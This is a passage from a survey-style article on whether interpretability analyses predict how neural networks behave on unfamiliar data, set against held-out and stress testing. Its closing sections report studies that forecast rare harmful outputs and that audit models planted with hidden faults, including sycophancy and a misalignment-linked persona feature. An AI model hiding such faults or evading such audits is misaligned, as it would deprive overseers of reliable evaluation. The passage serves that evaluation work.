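The first network scores $0.70 - 0.25 = 0.45$ and the second $0.80 - 0.65 = 0.15$. The second network's circuits change less from photographs to paintings, but it uses nearly the same circuit for dogs as for horses, so it scores lower. A network's final score is the average over all pairs of training domains.

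Circuits vary somewhat with the images used to find them, so the researchers also extracted each circuit several times from different images of the same domain. On PACS, these repeated circuits differed by 0.096 on average, compared with 0.501 for circuits from different domains, so the score reflects more than noise. It also ranked pairs of domains sensibly, with photographs and paintings the most alike and photographs and sketches the least.

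### The test on 48 networks

The main test used 48 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. Each domain in a data set took a turn as the unfamiliar one, so every data set supplied several shifts. Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. DomainNet has about 600,000 images in 345 classes and six styles, including quick doodles and infographics. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with OOD accuracy. Activation similarity means CKA, a standard way of comparing two sets of activations.

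| Measure | Images from the new domain | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | Unlabelled | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Activation similarity | None | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Agreement between networks | Unlabelled | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Held-out accuracy | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Dependency Depth Bias, transformers only | Unlabelled | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
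| Circuit Shift Score, transformers only | Unlabelled | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Circuit Alignment Score, transformers only | None | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Circuit Alignment Score | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Agreement and held-out accuracy performed almost equally, as expected, since they rank the models in nearly the same order. The Circuit Alignment Score beat both by a wide margin on all three data sets. Its DomainNet figure should probably be a little lower, because Banerjee and colleagues also give a correlation for each of the six domains, and these average 0.76, still well above the 0.62 for held-out accuracy. The Circuit Shift Score did even better on PACS, but it relies on altered images for calibration.

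The practical gain may be smaller than the correlations suggest. With cartoons as the unfamiliar domain, a shortlist had to contain five networks to include the best of the 48 when ranked by circuit alignment, seven when ranked by held-out accuracy, and 18 when ranked by thresholded confidence. Someone with enough labelled cartoons to test a shortlist would save two tests by using circuit alignment instead of held-out accuracy.

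Held-out accuracy was also an unusually weak baseline in this experiment. Its rank correlation on PACS was 0.73, compared with 0.88 in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, who used different networks and trained on one domain at a time. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but a gap of 0.15 for the same measure on the same images shows how much such figures depend on which networks researchers test. That gap is as large as circuit alignment's advantage over held-out accuracy on PACS.

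### What the score requires

Banerjee and colleagues' method needs no images from the new domain, so its prediction is a true forecast. It uses more than the "weights alone" they describe, because finding the circuits takes labelled images from every training domain. The comparison also needs at least two training domains, which a hospital with photographs from a single camera would not have. With only one, the score compares a domain with itself, and the rank correlation was between about 0.39 and 0.52.

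The method also requires adapters. In the experiments, these are part of the networks being tested, because the rest of each network is frozen. To score a finished classifier, a developer would have to add and train adapters, and would then be scoring a slightly different network.

Adapter size strongly affects the score. As Banerjee and colleagues made the adapters smaller on PACS, the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.48 while average OOD accuracy fell from 78.5 to 75.3 per cent. They think very small adapters can't express the differences between domains, so the circuits look alike. Scores are therefore comparable only between networks with the same adapter settings.

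The main results use the settings that gave the highest correlation with OOD accuracy. With other numbers of units, adapter sizes and cutoffs for connections, the correlation for PACS ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. The best number of units was 30 for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet. Someone without OOD labels couldn't choose settings by their correlation with OOD accuracy, but they could at least choose the number of units by finding where adding more stops improving the circuit's accuracy, which gave similar values.

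### What the theorem proves

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* also presents the score as the first with a proof that it recovers the true ranking. The proof has two parts, and only one of them is about circuits and domains that someone can measure. Suppose that two networks' scores differ by $m$ on average over all possible domains, and that this difference varies between domains with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a researcher samples $M$ domains at random, the chance of putting the two networks in the wrong order of circuit alignment is at most

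$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}$$

With three domains and $m = \sigma = 0.1$, the chance is at most one in three. It approaches zero as the number of domains grows, so the sampled ranking approaches the ranking by true circuit alignment, as expected for any average.

To get from the theorem to OOD accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a network with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher average score. They acknowledge this assumption and check it by measuring the correlation between the two across their 48 networks, but that correlation is also their main result. The theorem therefore gives no additional reason to expect the score to work on other networks.

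They do prove one connection between accuracy and circuits: a network that is perfectly accurate in every domain must have circuits that partly coincide across domains. The proof assumes that some images could occur in both domains, because the network must process those images the same way in each. This assumption is reasonable for two hospitals with similar cameras but not for photographs and sketches. The result also covers only perfect networks, which don't need ranking because they are all equally accurate.

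### Circuits or training objectives?

The 48 networks fall into groups by training objective. Plain training, which minimises the average error on all the training data, gave low circuit alignment and low OOD accuracy. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for one classifier that is best in every domain, gave high values of both. The other two objectives, CORAL and DANN, came in between. CORAL makes activations from different domains vary in the same way. DANN trains the network so that a second network can't identify which domain the activations came from.

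All three alternatives try to make a network treat its training domains alike, and circuit alignment measures how much it does. They might therefore raise the alignment score directly, whether or not the network copes better with a new domain. If they also happened to raise OOD accuracy in this experiment, the score would look like a good predictor even if it contained no information beyond which objective was used to train the network.

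Earlier evidence suggests that the difference in accuracy between objectives is unreliable. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testing framework for this kind of problem that includes PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet. They found that plain training, when carefully tuned, did about as well as more elaborate methods. Banerjee and colleagues used one learning rate and one fixed penalty strength for each objective, and trained only adapters. If better tuning let plain training match the other objectives, some of the pattern behind the 0.88 could disappear.

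Some evidence counts against this explanation. Among networks with the same training objective, the score still ranked architectures well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, so it contains information beyond the objective. That information may reflect differences between architectures, though, which a developer can also look up. On DomainNet's doodles, IRM networks with similar scores differed by up to 15 percentage points in accuracy.

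A useful comparison would be a predictor that uses only the objective, the architecture and the regularisation. Li and colleagues included one like this in their parentheses experiment, and on random splits it beat every internal measure. Banerjee and colleagues didn't include one, and they fixed the random seed, so no two of the 48 networks differed only by chance. Their results therefore don't show whether the score could have ranked McCoy's 100 BERT networks, which had identical settings and couldn't be ranked by held-out accuracy.

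### The same function by another route

Banerjee and colleagues argue that measures based on activations are bound to fail, because a good measure must distinguish networks that compute the same function through different circuits. They prove that a measure that depends only on a network's final activations on familiar data can't do this, since it may give the same value to a robust network and a fragile one.

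Whether the requirement makes sense depends on what "the same function" means. If two networks give the same answer for every possible image, they have the same accuracy on every data set, however different their circuits are. A perfect predictor of OOD accuracy would therefore have to give them equal scores.

The proof uses a weaker condition, in which the two networks behave identically on familiar data but may differ elsewhere. We need to tell such networks apart, but we can't do so from their final activations on familiar data. Their circuits might let us, because they contain information about parts of the computation that familiar data don't reveal. But a change of circuit isn't necessarily a bad sign. A network that correctly recognised dogs by their fur in photographs and by their outline in sketches would get a low alignment score, even though both methods work.

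Another difficulty is that many circuits can compute the same answer, as Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny XOR network, where 85 different circuits each did so perfectly. If a large network has many adequate circuits for "dog", an extraction method could find one in photographs and another in paintings even if the network's computation hadn't changed. The repeated extractions suggest that this is uncommon within a domain, at least with one extraction method, but they can't rule it out between domains.

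### Geometry and new classes

Chou and colleagues, who compare their markers to cholesterol tests, skip circuits altogether. They look at the activations in a network's next-to-last layer. All the images of one class form a cloud of points there, and the final layer has to separate the clouds. Suppose we project the clouds onto a few random dimensions. The smallest number of dimensions that leaves at least an even chance of separating them is

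$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

where $P$ is the number of classes. The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads, and the radius $R$ is its size relative to the distance of its centre. The utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1, and is low when the network has squeezed its clouds in ways that do little to separate them. All three give more weight to the points that matter most for the boundary between classes.

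With ten classes, $R = 1$, $\Psi = 0.9$ and $D = 10$, the formula gives about 56 dimensions. With $D = 8$ it gives about 44, so the familiar classes are easier to separate. But when Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings, those with lower $D$ and lower $\Psi$ did worse on classes that were not in the training data, although their accuracy on familiar classes was similar. The researchers suggest that these networks had become too specialised and used only a small set of features.

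They then tried the markers on 20 architectures from the public library PyTorch. Each comes with two sets of weights, and the newer set always has higher accuracy on ImageNet. They compared the two sets on nine other collections, such as photographs of flowers, cars and skin conditions. If $D$ and $\Psi$ were both higher for one set, they predicted that it would do better. For 14 architectures, the published results include a prediction for each collection, and 92 of these 126 predictions (73 per cent) were right. Choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 per cent of the time.

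Held-out accuracy fails strikingly here, but an even simpler rule, always choosing the older weights, would have been right about 85 times out of 126, or 67 per cent. The markers ranked the older weights higher for 13 of the 14 architectures, so their advantage over this rule comes entirely from WideResNet-50, where they ranked the newer weights higher and were right on eight of the nine collections. For the largest vision transformer, they were right on only one of the nine.

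These results also rest on a different measure of success from the others in this comparison. A network trained on ImageNet has no output for a particular species of flower, so Chou and colleagues train a new final layer on labelled examples from each collection. They measure how much useful information the earlier layers still contain, rather than whether the network's own answers remain correct after a shift.

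A network can do well once its final layer is retrained and still do badly without retraining. Suppose network A's last hidden layer contains both $c$ and $s$. A new final layer, trained where $s$ is useless, would put all its weight on $c$ and reach 90 per cent, but without retraining A scores 50 per cent. Chou and colleagues also tested the ordinary case, using blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images of the same ten classes. On these images, held-out accuracy was the best predictor of performance, and the geometric pattern that had predicted transfer to new classes was no longer predictive. These markers are therefore unsuitable for the hospital with ten retinal classifiers and a new camera.

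### Combining familiar parts

Some researchers have built similar measures for tasks where each part of an input is familiar but the combination is new. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines circuit stability as a model's ability to apply a consistent reasoning process to different inputs, such as using the same circuit to add two-digit and six-digit numbers. Sun uses arithmetic and true-or-false expressions to argue that stability predicts how well a model handles longer or differently structured problems.

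Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, measure something more specific. In the toy language SCAN, replacing "jump" with "walk" ought to change a network's activations in much the same way whether the rest of the command is "twice" or "left". They use activation patching to measure how consistent such changes are, and call the result the Compositional Modularity Index. If the index is at least $\mathcal{M}_0$ on training data, they prove that

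$$\text{extra error on new combinations} \;\le\; C\,(1 - \mathcal{M}_0) + \text{statistical terms}$$

for some constant $C$. The guarantee becomes tighter as the index approaches 1. Without a value for $C$, it doesn't say how much error to expect from a network that scores 0.8, and a network with a low index may still generalise well.

Homomorphism error tests a related property, whether a network combines its representations of the parts into a representation of the whole by a regular rule. Here $h(a)$ and $h(b)$ represent the parts, and $f$ is a simple function fitted to familiar combinations. The error is the distance between $f(h(a), h(b))$ and the network's actual representation of the whole, $h(ab)$. Both this measure and the modularity index require dividing the input into parts, which is easy for a command like "jump twice" but hard for a photograph of a retina.

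In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) study how a network's internal decision process changes between training and test examples, which doesn't require such a division. Like the Circuit Shift Score, their method needs examples from the new setting, so it can help explain or detect a failure there but can't rank networks before anyone has collected those examples.

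## Does a mechanism found on familiar data still operate on unfamiliar data?

Anyone who predicts a network's behavior from a mechanism found on familiar inputs assumes that the same mechanism will produce the network's answers on unfamiliar ones. Researchers have tested this assumption for circuits, simplified copies of networks and feature dictionaries.

### A circuit for finding the right name

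Most people would complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit for it in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and described its algorithm in three steps: find all the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Some attention heads detect the second "John", others use that information to steer attention away from John, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

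This algorithm should fail if both names appear twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by inserting "Mary was happy" before the last clause. In another version they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary appeared three times. They measured the log probability of "Mary" minus that of "John". A difference of 2.118, for example, means the network gives "Mary" about 8.3 times the probability of "John", or an 89 per cent probability if these were the only options.

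| Prompt | Whole network | Original circuit alone | Circuit found on the new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.484 | 3.119 | |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The network still preferred the right name, although the algorithm would not produce that preference. The isolated circuit's preference was stronger than the full network's, and 2.6 times as large with three Marys. Nainani and colleagues attributed the difference to the testing method, in which researchers fix everything outside the circuit at average values. The original circuit includes connections that carry information about the second "John", but none for a second "Mary", because the original prompts never had one. During the test, information about Mary's repetition therefore didn't reach the circuit, and it suppressed only John.

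When the team searched for circuits again on the new prompts, they found the same 26 components and all 110 original connections, plus 10 or 20 connections from the extra Marys. Someone with only the original prompts would have had no reason to include those extra connections. Although the network reused the original parts, neither the three-step algorithm nor the isolated circuit predicted its behavior well. The algorithm predicted no preference between the names, the isolated circuit predicted almost no change, and the network's actual preference fell in between. The algorithm did get the direction right, since each repetition of "Mary" weakened the network's preference for that name.

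### Half a circuit that transfers

He, Zhang and colleagues (*Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, 2026) studied circuits that form through grokking, a jump in accuracy on unseen cases long after a network has fitted its training data. Their networks had to combine two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", to work out when Barack's wife was born. In training, the networks saw 40,000 artificial facts individually, but 2,000 of these never appeared in a two-step question. The out-of-distribution test used two-step questions built from those 2,000 facts.

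Ordinary transformers struggle with this task because they tend to look up facts in early layers, and the later layers can't look up a second fact once the first lookup has produced "Michelle". He and colleagues therefore used transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. They decoded each layer's activations to check for the intermediate answer. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. During the next 200,000, it began to produce the right intermediate answer on OOD questions, and its final answers stabilised after a million steps.

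The researchers then taught the network 2,000 new facts, along with some of the old ones. When a question needed a new fact in the first step, the network could often combine it with an old fact immediately. When the new fact was needed in the second step, the network still produced the right intermediate answer but failed to reach the final one. In both cases, it would have passed a check that looked only for "Michelle" in the middle layers.

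Examining activations can still reveal differences between networks that do not show up in their OOD scores. Another network, trained on extra questions that used the held-out facts in the second step, reached similar accuracy on the original OOD test without producing the intermediate answer. It had memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. The researchers tried only a few training mixtures, and their results apply only to networks that reuse their layers.

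### Simplified copies of a network

People often study a network through a simpler version of it, for example one that keeps only the few directions in which the network's activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) built such versions and ran them alongside the original networks on unfamiliar data.

Their networks read strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and had to choose the right closing bracket. To do this, an attention head in the second layer finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It compares a list of numbers for the current position, the query $\mathbf{q}$, with a list for each earlier position, the key $\mathbf{k}$, and attends most where $\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{k}$ is highest. If the columns of $V$ are the main directions of the queries and keys on training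 data, the simplified head uses

$$\mathbf{q}^\top V V^\top \mathbf{k}$$

Suppose the first number in each key is 1 at odd depths and −1 at even depths, and the second is a tenth of the depth. With the query $(1, 1)$, keys at depths 1, 2 and 3 score 1.1, −0.8 and 1.3, so the head picks depth 3. If we drop the second number because it varies little, the keys score 1, −1 and 1. The simplified head still distinguishes depth 3 from depth 2, but not from depth 1.

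In the real networks, too, the simplified version with only four directions made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Friedman and colleagues found that the main directions captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but missed finer ones that the network needed for the unfamiliar arrangements.

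A different simplification put all of the head's attention on the highest-scoring position. It matched the original closely on both familiar and unfamiliar arrangements. But on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, so it would have given too optimistic a forecast.

The team found the same problem in somewhat larger networks trained on Java when they tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified versions diverged most from the originals on closing brackets and on names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, left 75 per cent of correct predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java caused no noticeable problem. These are all small networks, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They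 suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would make the problem worse.

### Dictionaries that change with their training

A sparse autoencoder is also a simplified description of a network, fitted to particular data. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues studied the direction in a chat model's activations that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. Autoencoders trained on general text could not express this direction well with a few recognisable features, while those trained on conversations did better. Someone who looked for the cause of refusals with an autoencoder trained on general text might therefore miss it.

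Even the same data can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in random seed. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the activations. They matched the features of the two dictionaries separately by each direction, making the matched directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair of features as shared if both matchings paired them with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this standard, two dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

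Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest available match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. So if a developer finds no feature for surgical ink in one dictionary, the network may still represent ink. An older type of autoencoder, which uses a penalty to keep features sparse, gave more consistent results than the newer TopK type.

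A dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well even when few of its features match those learned from more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. Dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens were only modestly worse at reconstruction, but for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, just 2 per cent of the features closely matched those of the 500-million-token dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

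This instability may matter less for prediction than for naming features. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstructing activations or predicting the model's output. Two dictionaries could therefore divide the activations differently and still lead to the same forecast. Researchers can check this by making the forecast from each dictionary and comparing the results.

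### Measuring how far a dictionary has drifted

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure how well a dictionary's main directions match those a network uses on new data. They take the $r$ directions that carry most of the network's activations on the new data, and the $r$ main directions of the dictionary. If $\Pi_{OOD}$ and $\Pi_{dec}$ are the matrices that project onto these two sets, the faithfulness gap is

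$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{OOD} - \Pi_{dec}\|_F$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With one direction on each side and an angle $\theta$ between them, the gap is $\sqrt{2}\sin\theta$. Suppose a network has two activations, and on new data the average squared activation is 10 along its main direction and 2 at right angles to it. A dictionary that keeps only the main direction loses 2. If its direction is 30 degrees off, it loses 4. Lim and colleagues prove in general that the extra loss lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$.

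In a toy network, the gap and the reconstruction error both rose steadily as the researchers made the shift more severe. They then measured the gap in GPT-2 small for an SAE and for a transcoder, a similar tool that predicts the output of one part of a layer from its input. With 64 directions, the largest possible gap is 11.31.

| Tool | Familiar text | Newer web pages | Financial filings | Prompts that invite false answers |
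|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |

The transcoder's results fit the theory well. The SAE's gap was already close to the maximum on familiar text, so distribution shift can't explain most of the gap.

The gap is also an imperfect guide to whether an explanation is causally faithful. To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the 32 most influential features and measured the drop in the predicted word's score as a ratio of the drop from removing all the features. The transcoder's ratio was 1.017 on newer web pages and 1.025 on financial filings, although its gap was much larger for the filings. On the prompts that invite false answers, the ratio was 0.737. Ratios on different kinds of text are only roughly comparable, but they don't always fall as the gap grows.

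The paper's repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, first rotates the dictionary to match the new activations, then refits the directions that write features back. On the prompts that invite false answers, rotation alone closed the gap completely but lowered the transcoder's causal score from 0.74 to 0.44. Both steps together raised it to 0.96. The repair takes seconds and needs no labels, but it does need activations from the new setting, so it can't be used to forecast behavior there in advance.

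The repair also doesn't change which features respond to an input, so the living-room feature that Kantamneni and colleagues studied would still not respond to the French phrase. Because the repair changes what a feature contributes to the output, a description written for the old dictionary may no longer fit.

### Certifying a circuit

The circuit that researchers find also depends on the examples they use. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the components that don't depend on the particular examples. For a class such as "African crocodile", they start with 50 photographs and an existing method that ranks the network's channels, each of which applies one filter across the image. They delete each photograph with probability 0.6, find a circuit from the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a channel in the certified circuit only if they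 can be confident that it would appear in more than 95 per cent of such runs.

The guarantee comes from counting runs. If someone replaces one photograph, the 60 per cent of runs that had deleted it come out the same. At worst, the channel disappears from all the others, which leaves it in at least $0.95 - 0.40 = 0.55$ of the runs, still a majority. For a threshold $\tau$, deletion probability $p$ and $r$ changes to the data, the majority is safe if

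$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$$

With these settings, the guarantee covers only one change, because two could reduce the share to 0.31. For some language tasks, the researchers deleted 99 per cent of the examples at a time, and the guarantee could cover 59 changes.

Anani and colleagues' proof is slightly weaker than their description of the certified circuit as provably unchanged. A channel that falls from 95 to 55 per cent keeps its majority but no longer meets the threshold, so it would drop out of the certified circuit as undecided. More importantly for OOD prediction, the proof doesn't cover shifts such as a new camera or a new country, which are far larger changes than replacing one crocodile photograph in 50. Evidence about those shifts has to come from experiments.

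The table gives the results for the image classifier ResNet-101, in per cent. The researchers found all the circuits on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong) | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| OOD-CV (unusual surroundings, poses and weather) | 20 | 73 | 93 |
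| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside the network's 1,000 classes) | 81 | 93 | 98 |

Certification helped much less with a vision transformer, where the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

### How can part of a network score 94 per cent when the whole scores 7?

The result for ImageNet-A looks as though a far better classifier were hidden inside the network. But the accuracy in the last two columns has an unusual definition. Each class $c$ has its own circuit $C_c$, and the score is

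$$\text{cACC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{Y}} \big(\text{accuracy of } C_c \text{ on images of class } c\big)$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes tested. The crocodile circuit sees only images from the crocodile class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture in the world would score 100 per cent. The full network has to choose between 1,000 answers without this help.

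Suppose the network misclassifies a photograph of a crocodile, scoring it 5 for "crocodile" and 7 for "canoe". The crocodile circuit leaves out many channels that support "canoe", so its scores are 4 and 1, and it classifies the photograph correctly. On a photograph of an empty canoe, the network's scores might be 2 and 9, and the circuit's 2 and 1.5. The circuit would then misclassify the canoe as a crocodile, but its evaluation doesn't include this photograph.

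The ImageNet-O results suggest that this happens. None of the network's possible answers is correct for those images, yet the certified circuits give the expected label 98 per cent of the time. That looks more like a strong bias towards one answer than better recognition of the images. Also, the reported score for each circuit type is from whichever size did best on each test set, and choosing that size requires labels.

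Some of the improvement may still be real. In the circuit for digital watches, the channels that certification removed often responded to hands and wrists, which are plausible spurious features. Researchers could test whether the improvement is real by running every class's circuit on every image and accepting the most confident prediction, or by counting how often the crocodile circuit labels other things "crocodile". Anani and colleagues report neither test. If the combined circuits did well on ImageNet-A, the network would contain the parts of a better classifier, which a developer might want to use.

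Even then, the circuits would not describe the network that people use. That network fails on 93 per cent of these images, so circuits that described it faithfully should also fail on most of them. Someone who used the circuits to forecast the network's accuracy would have overestimated it by 87 percentage points. The circuits for finding names had the same fault on a smaller scale, because in both cases the researchers had switched off parts of the network that contribute to its mistakes.

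In the language results, a single circuit handles the whole task, which avoids the problem of having one circuit per answer. On a harder version of the name task with distracting clauses, GPT-2 small was right 79 per cent of the time and the certified circuit 91 per cent. The circuit may do better here because ablation removes some of the distraction.

### What to check before deployment

A developer can compare an explanation with the whole network on deliberately shifted inputs, such as reworded prompts or photographs with altered backgrounds. The explanation should reproduce the network's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so a circuit that doesn't match the network fails this check even if it is more accurate. For image circuits, the comparison also has to include pictures of other classes.

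The developer should then ablate the circuit's components inside the otherwise intact network, again on shifted inputs, because Li and colleagues found that the effect of ablation on familiar data does little to predict its effect elsewhere. If the network's answers hardly change, something else is producing them. Searching for the circuit again on the shifted inputs can reveal missing connections, as it did with the extra Marys. If a mechanism has several steps, the developer needs to test each one, since the network that found "Michelle" could still fail at the next step.

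Unlabelled inputs from the new setting allow better checks. Even without biopsy results, the skin classifier's developers could run it on the new clinic's photographs and test whether their dictionary still reconstructs the activations and whether ablating the ink feature still changes the diagnoses.

Without any inputs from the new setting, the developer still faces the extrapolator's circle and has to guess which artificial shifts resemble the real one. A mechanism that still works on new arrangements of brackets may fail at new nesting depths. It helps to vary whatever the mechanism depends on. For the name circuit, repeating names in different combinations would have exposed the gap in the three-step algorithm within a few prompts.

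## Do internal analyses predict better than held-out evaluation and stress tests?

A developer with a week to work on the skin classifier could trace its circuits or test it on photographs of moles with and without ink. Tracing circuits is the better use of the week only if it predicts the classifier's behavior on unfamiliar inputs better than the photograph tests would. Few studies have compared internal analysis with such tests on equal terms.

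### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, both methods have to predict the same thing. A probe that flags doubtful answers can't be compared directly with a stress test that measures average accuracy under a new camera. Both methods also need the same labelled data and roughly the same amount of work. If only one gets 50 labelled photographs from a new clinic, the comparison mostly measures the value of those photographs. Forecasts have to be fixed before anyone sees the outcomes, which rules out choosing settings by their correlation with out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, as they were chosen for the main Circuit Alignment Score results. The held-out evaluation and stress tests should be as strong as a competent tester could make them.

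Most studies do not meet this last condition. Counterfactual simulation was compared with the model's confidence and ordinary probes, and Lu and colleagues compared their interference measure on language models only with a random order. These baselines are popular because they take almost no effort, need no new labels, and give a number for every answer, so researchers can compare AUC-ROC scores directly. A stress test takes more work because researchers have to think of a distribution shift, build the inputs and label them. Its result also describes a group of inputs rather than one answer.

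Internal analyses could be compared with stronger baselines, though. A tester could predict single answers by putting each question to the model in ten different wordings and counting how often the answer changes. This requires running the model repeatedly, but so does counterfactual simulation. A tester could rank image classifiers by their accuracy on blurred and recoloured copies of the held-out photographs. In Li and colleagues' parentheses experiment, even the training settings were a strong baseline.

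### The case for testing behaviour

A stress test measures the behaviour the developer cares about. If erasing the ink changes 200 of 1,000 diagnoses, the developer can see the effect without checking whether an explanation is faithful.

Searching for such tests has also become cheap. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system called CHIVE, in which one language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another and edits the prompt to find the cause. Each investigation takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about one to two dollars. In one case, the parameter names in a short piece of code misled Google's Gemma-3-27B about what the arithmetic did. The code produces random numbers, and Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigating model renamed the two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the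 error in only 1 of 30.

Tests are still tiny compared with actual use. A test of 1,000 requests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000, and a popular language model handles billions of requests a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from the small number to the large one. For each request they estimate $p$, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has $p = 0.001$, which tells a tester more than a single refusal does. They then convert each probability to a score:

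$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of very large and very small observations, suggests that among the highest scores, the share of requests above a given score follows

$$\log(\text{share of requests scoring above } \psi) = a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives the score that one request in $n$ should exceed, and converting back gives the probability $Q(n)$:

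$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The formula implies that $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose that one request in 100 has a probability above $10^{-4}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The forecast is then that one request in 10,000 has a probability above $10^{-2.25}$, about 0.006, and one in 100,000 has a probability above $10^{-1.69}$, about 0.02. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 requests would therefore probably receive, among 100,000 requests, one with about a 2 per cent chance of success.

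Small probabilities also add up. If the model answers each request once, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

With 100,000 requests and a probability of 0.00001 for each, this is about 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, but some forecasts were far enough off to bring the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude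 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale word. The average error in that experiment was a factor of about 1.5.

This method forecasts failures that no test had shown, without using the model's activations. But the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues didn't study distribution shift. The method can forecast how often a rare failure will occur as the number of familiar requests grows, but not what will happen with a kind of request that nobody sampled, such as a jailbreak invented after the model's release. It would still be a good baseline for judging internal early warnings. For instance, when OpenAI's persona feature became more active in a model with a misalignment score of 0, repeated sampling might have found small probabilities of misbehaviour that the score missed.

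### What tests can miss

The results of an automated search depend on what it is told to look for. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has one language model hold staged conversations with another, starting from a list of written instructions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran it with its default list, much of which concerns opportunities for serious sabotage, on models that had other hidden faults. An investigating agent that could read Petri's results found the fault in 30.9 per cent of runs, compared with 35.5 per cent for the same agent without them. In runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test possibilities raised in the summaries. The results helped with one fault, a tendency to agree with users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs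 with the results and 17 without them.

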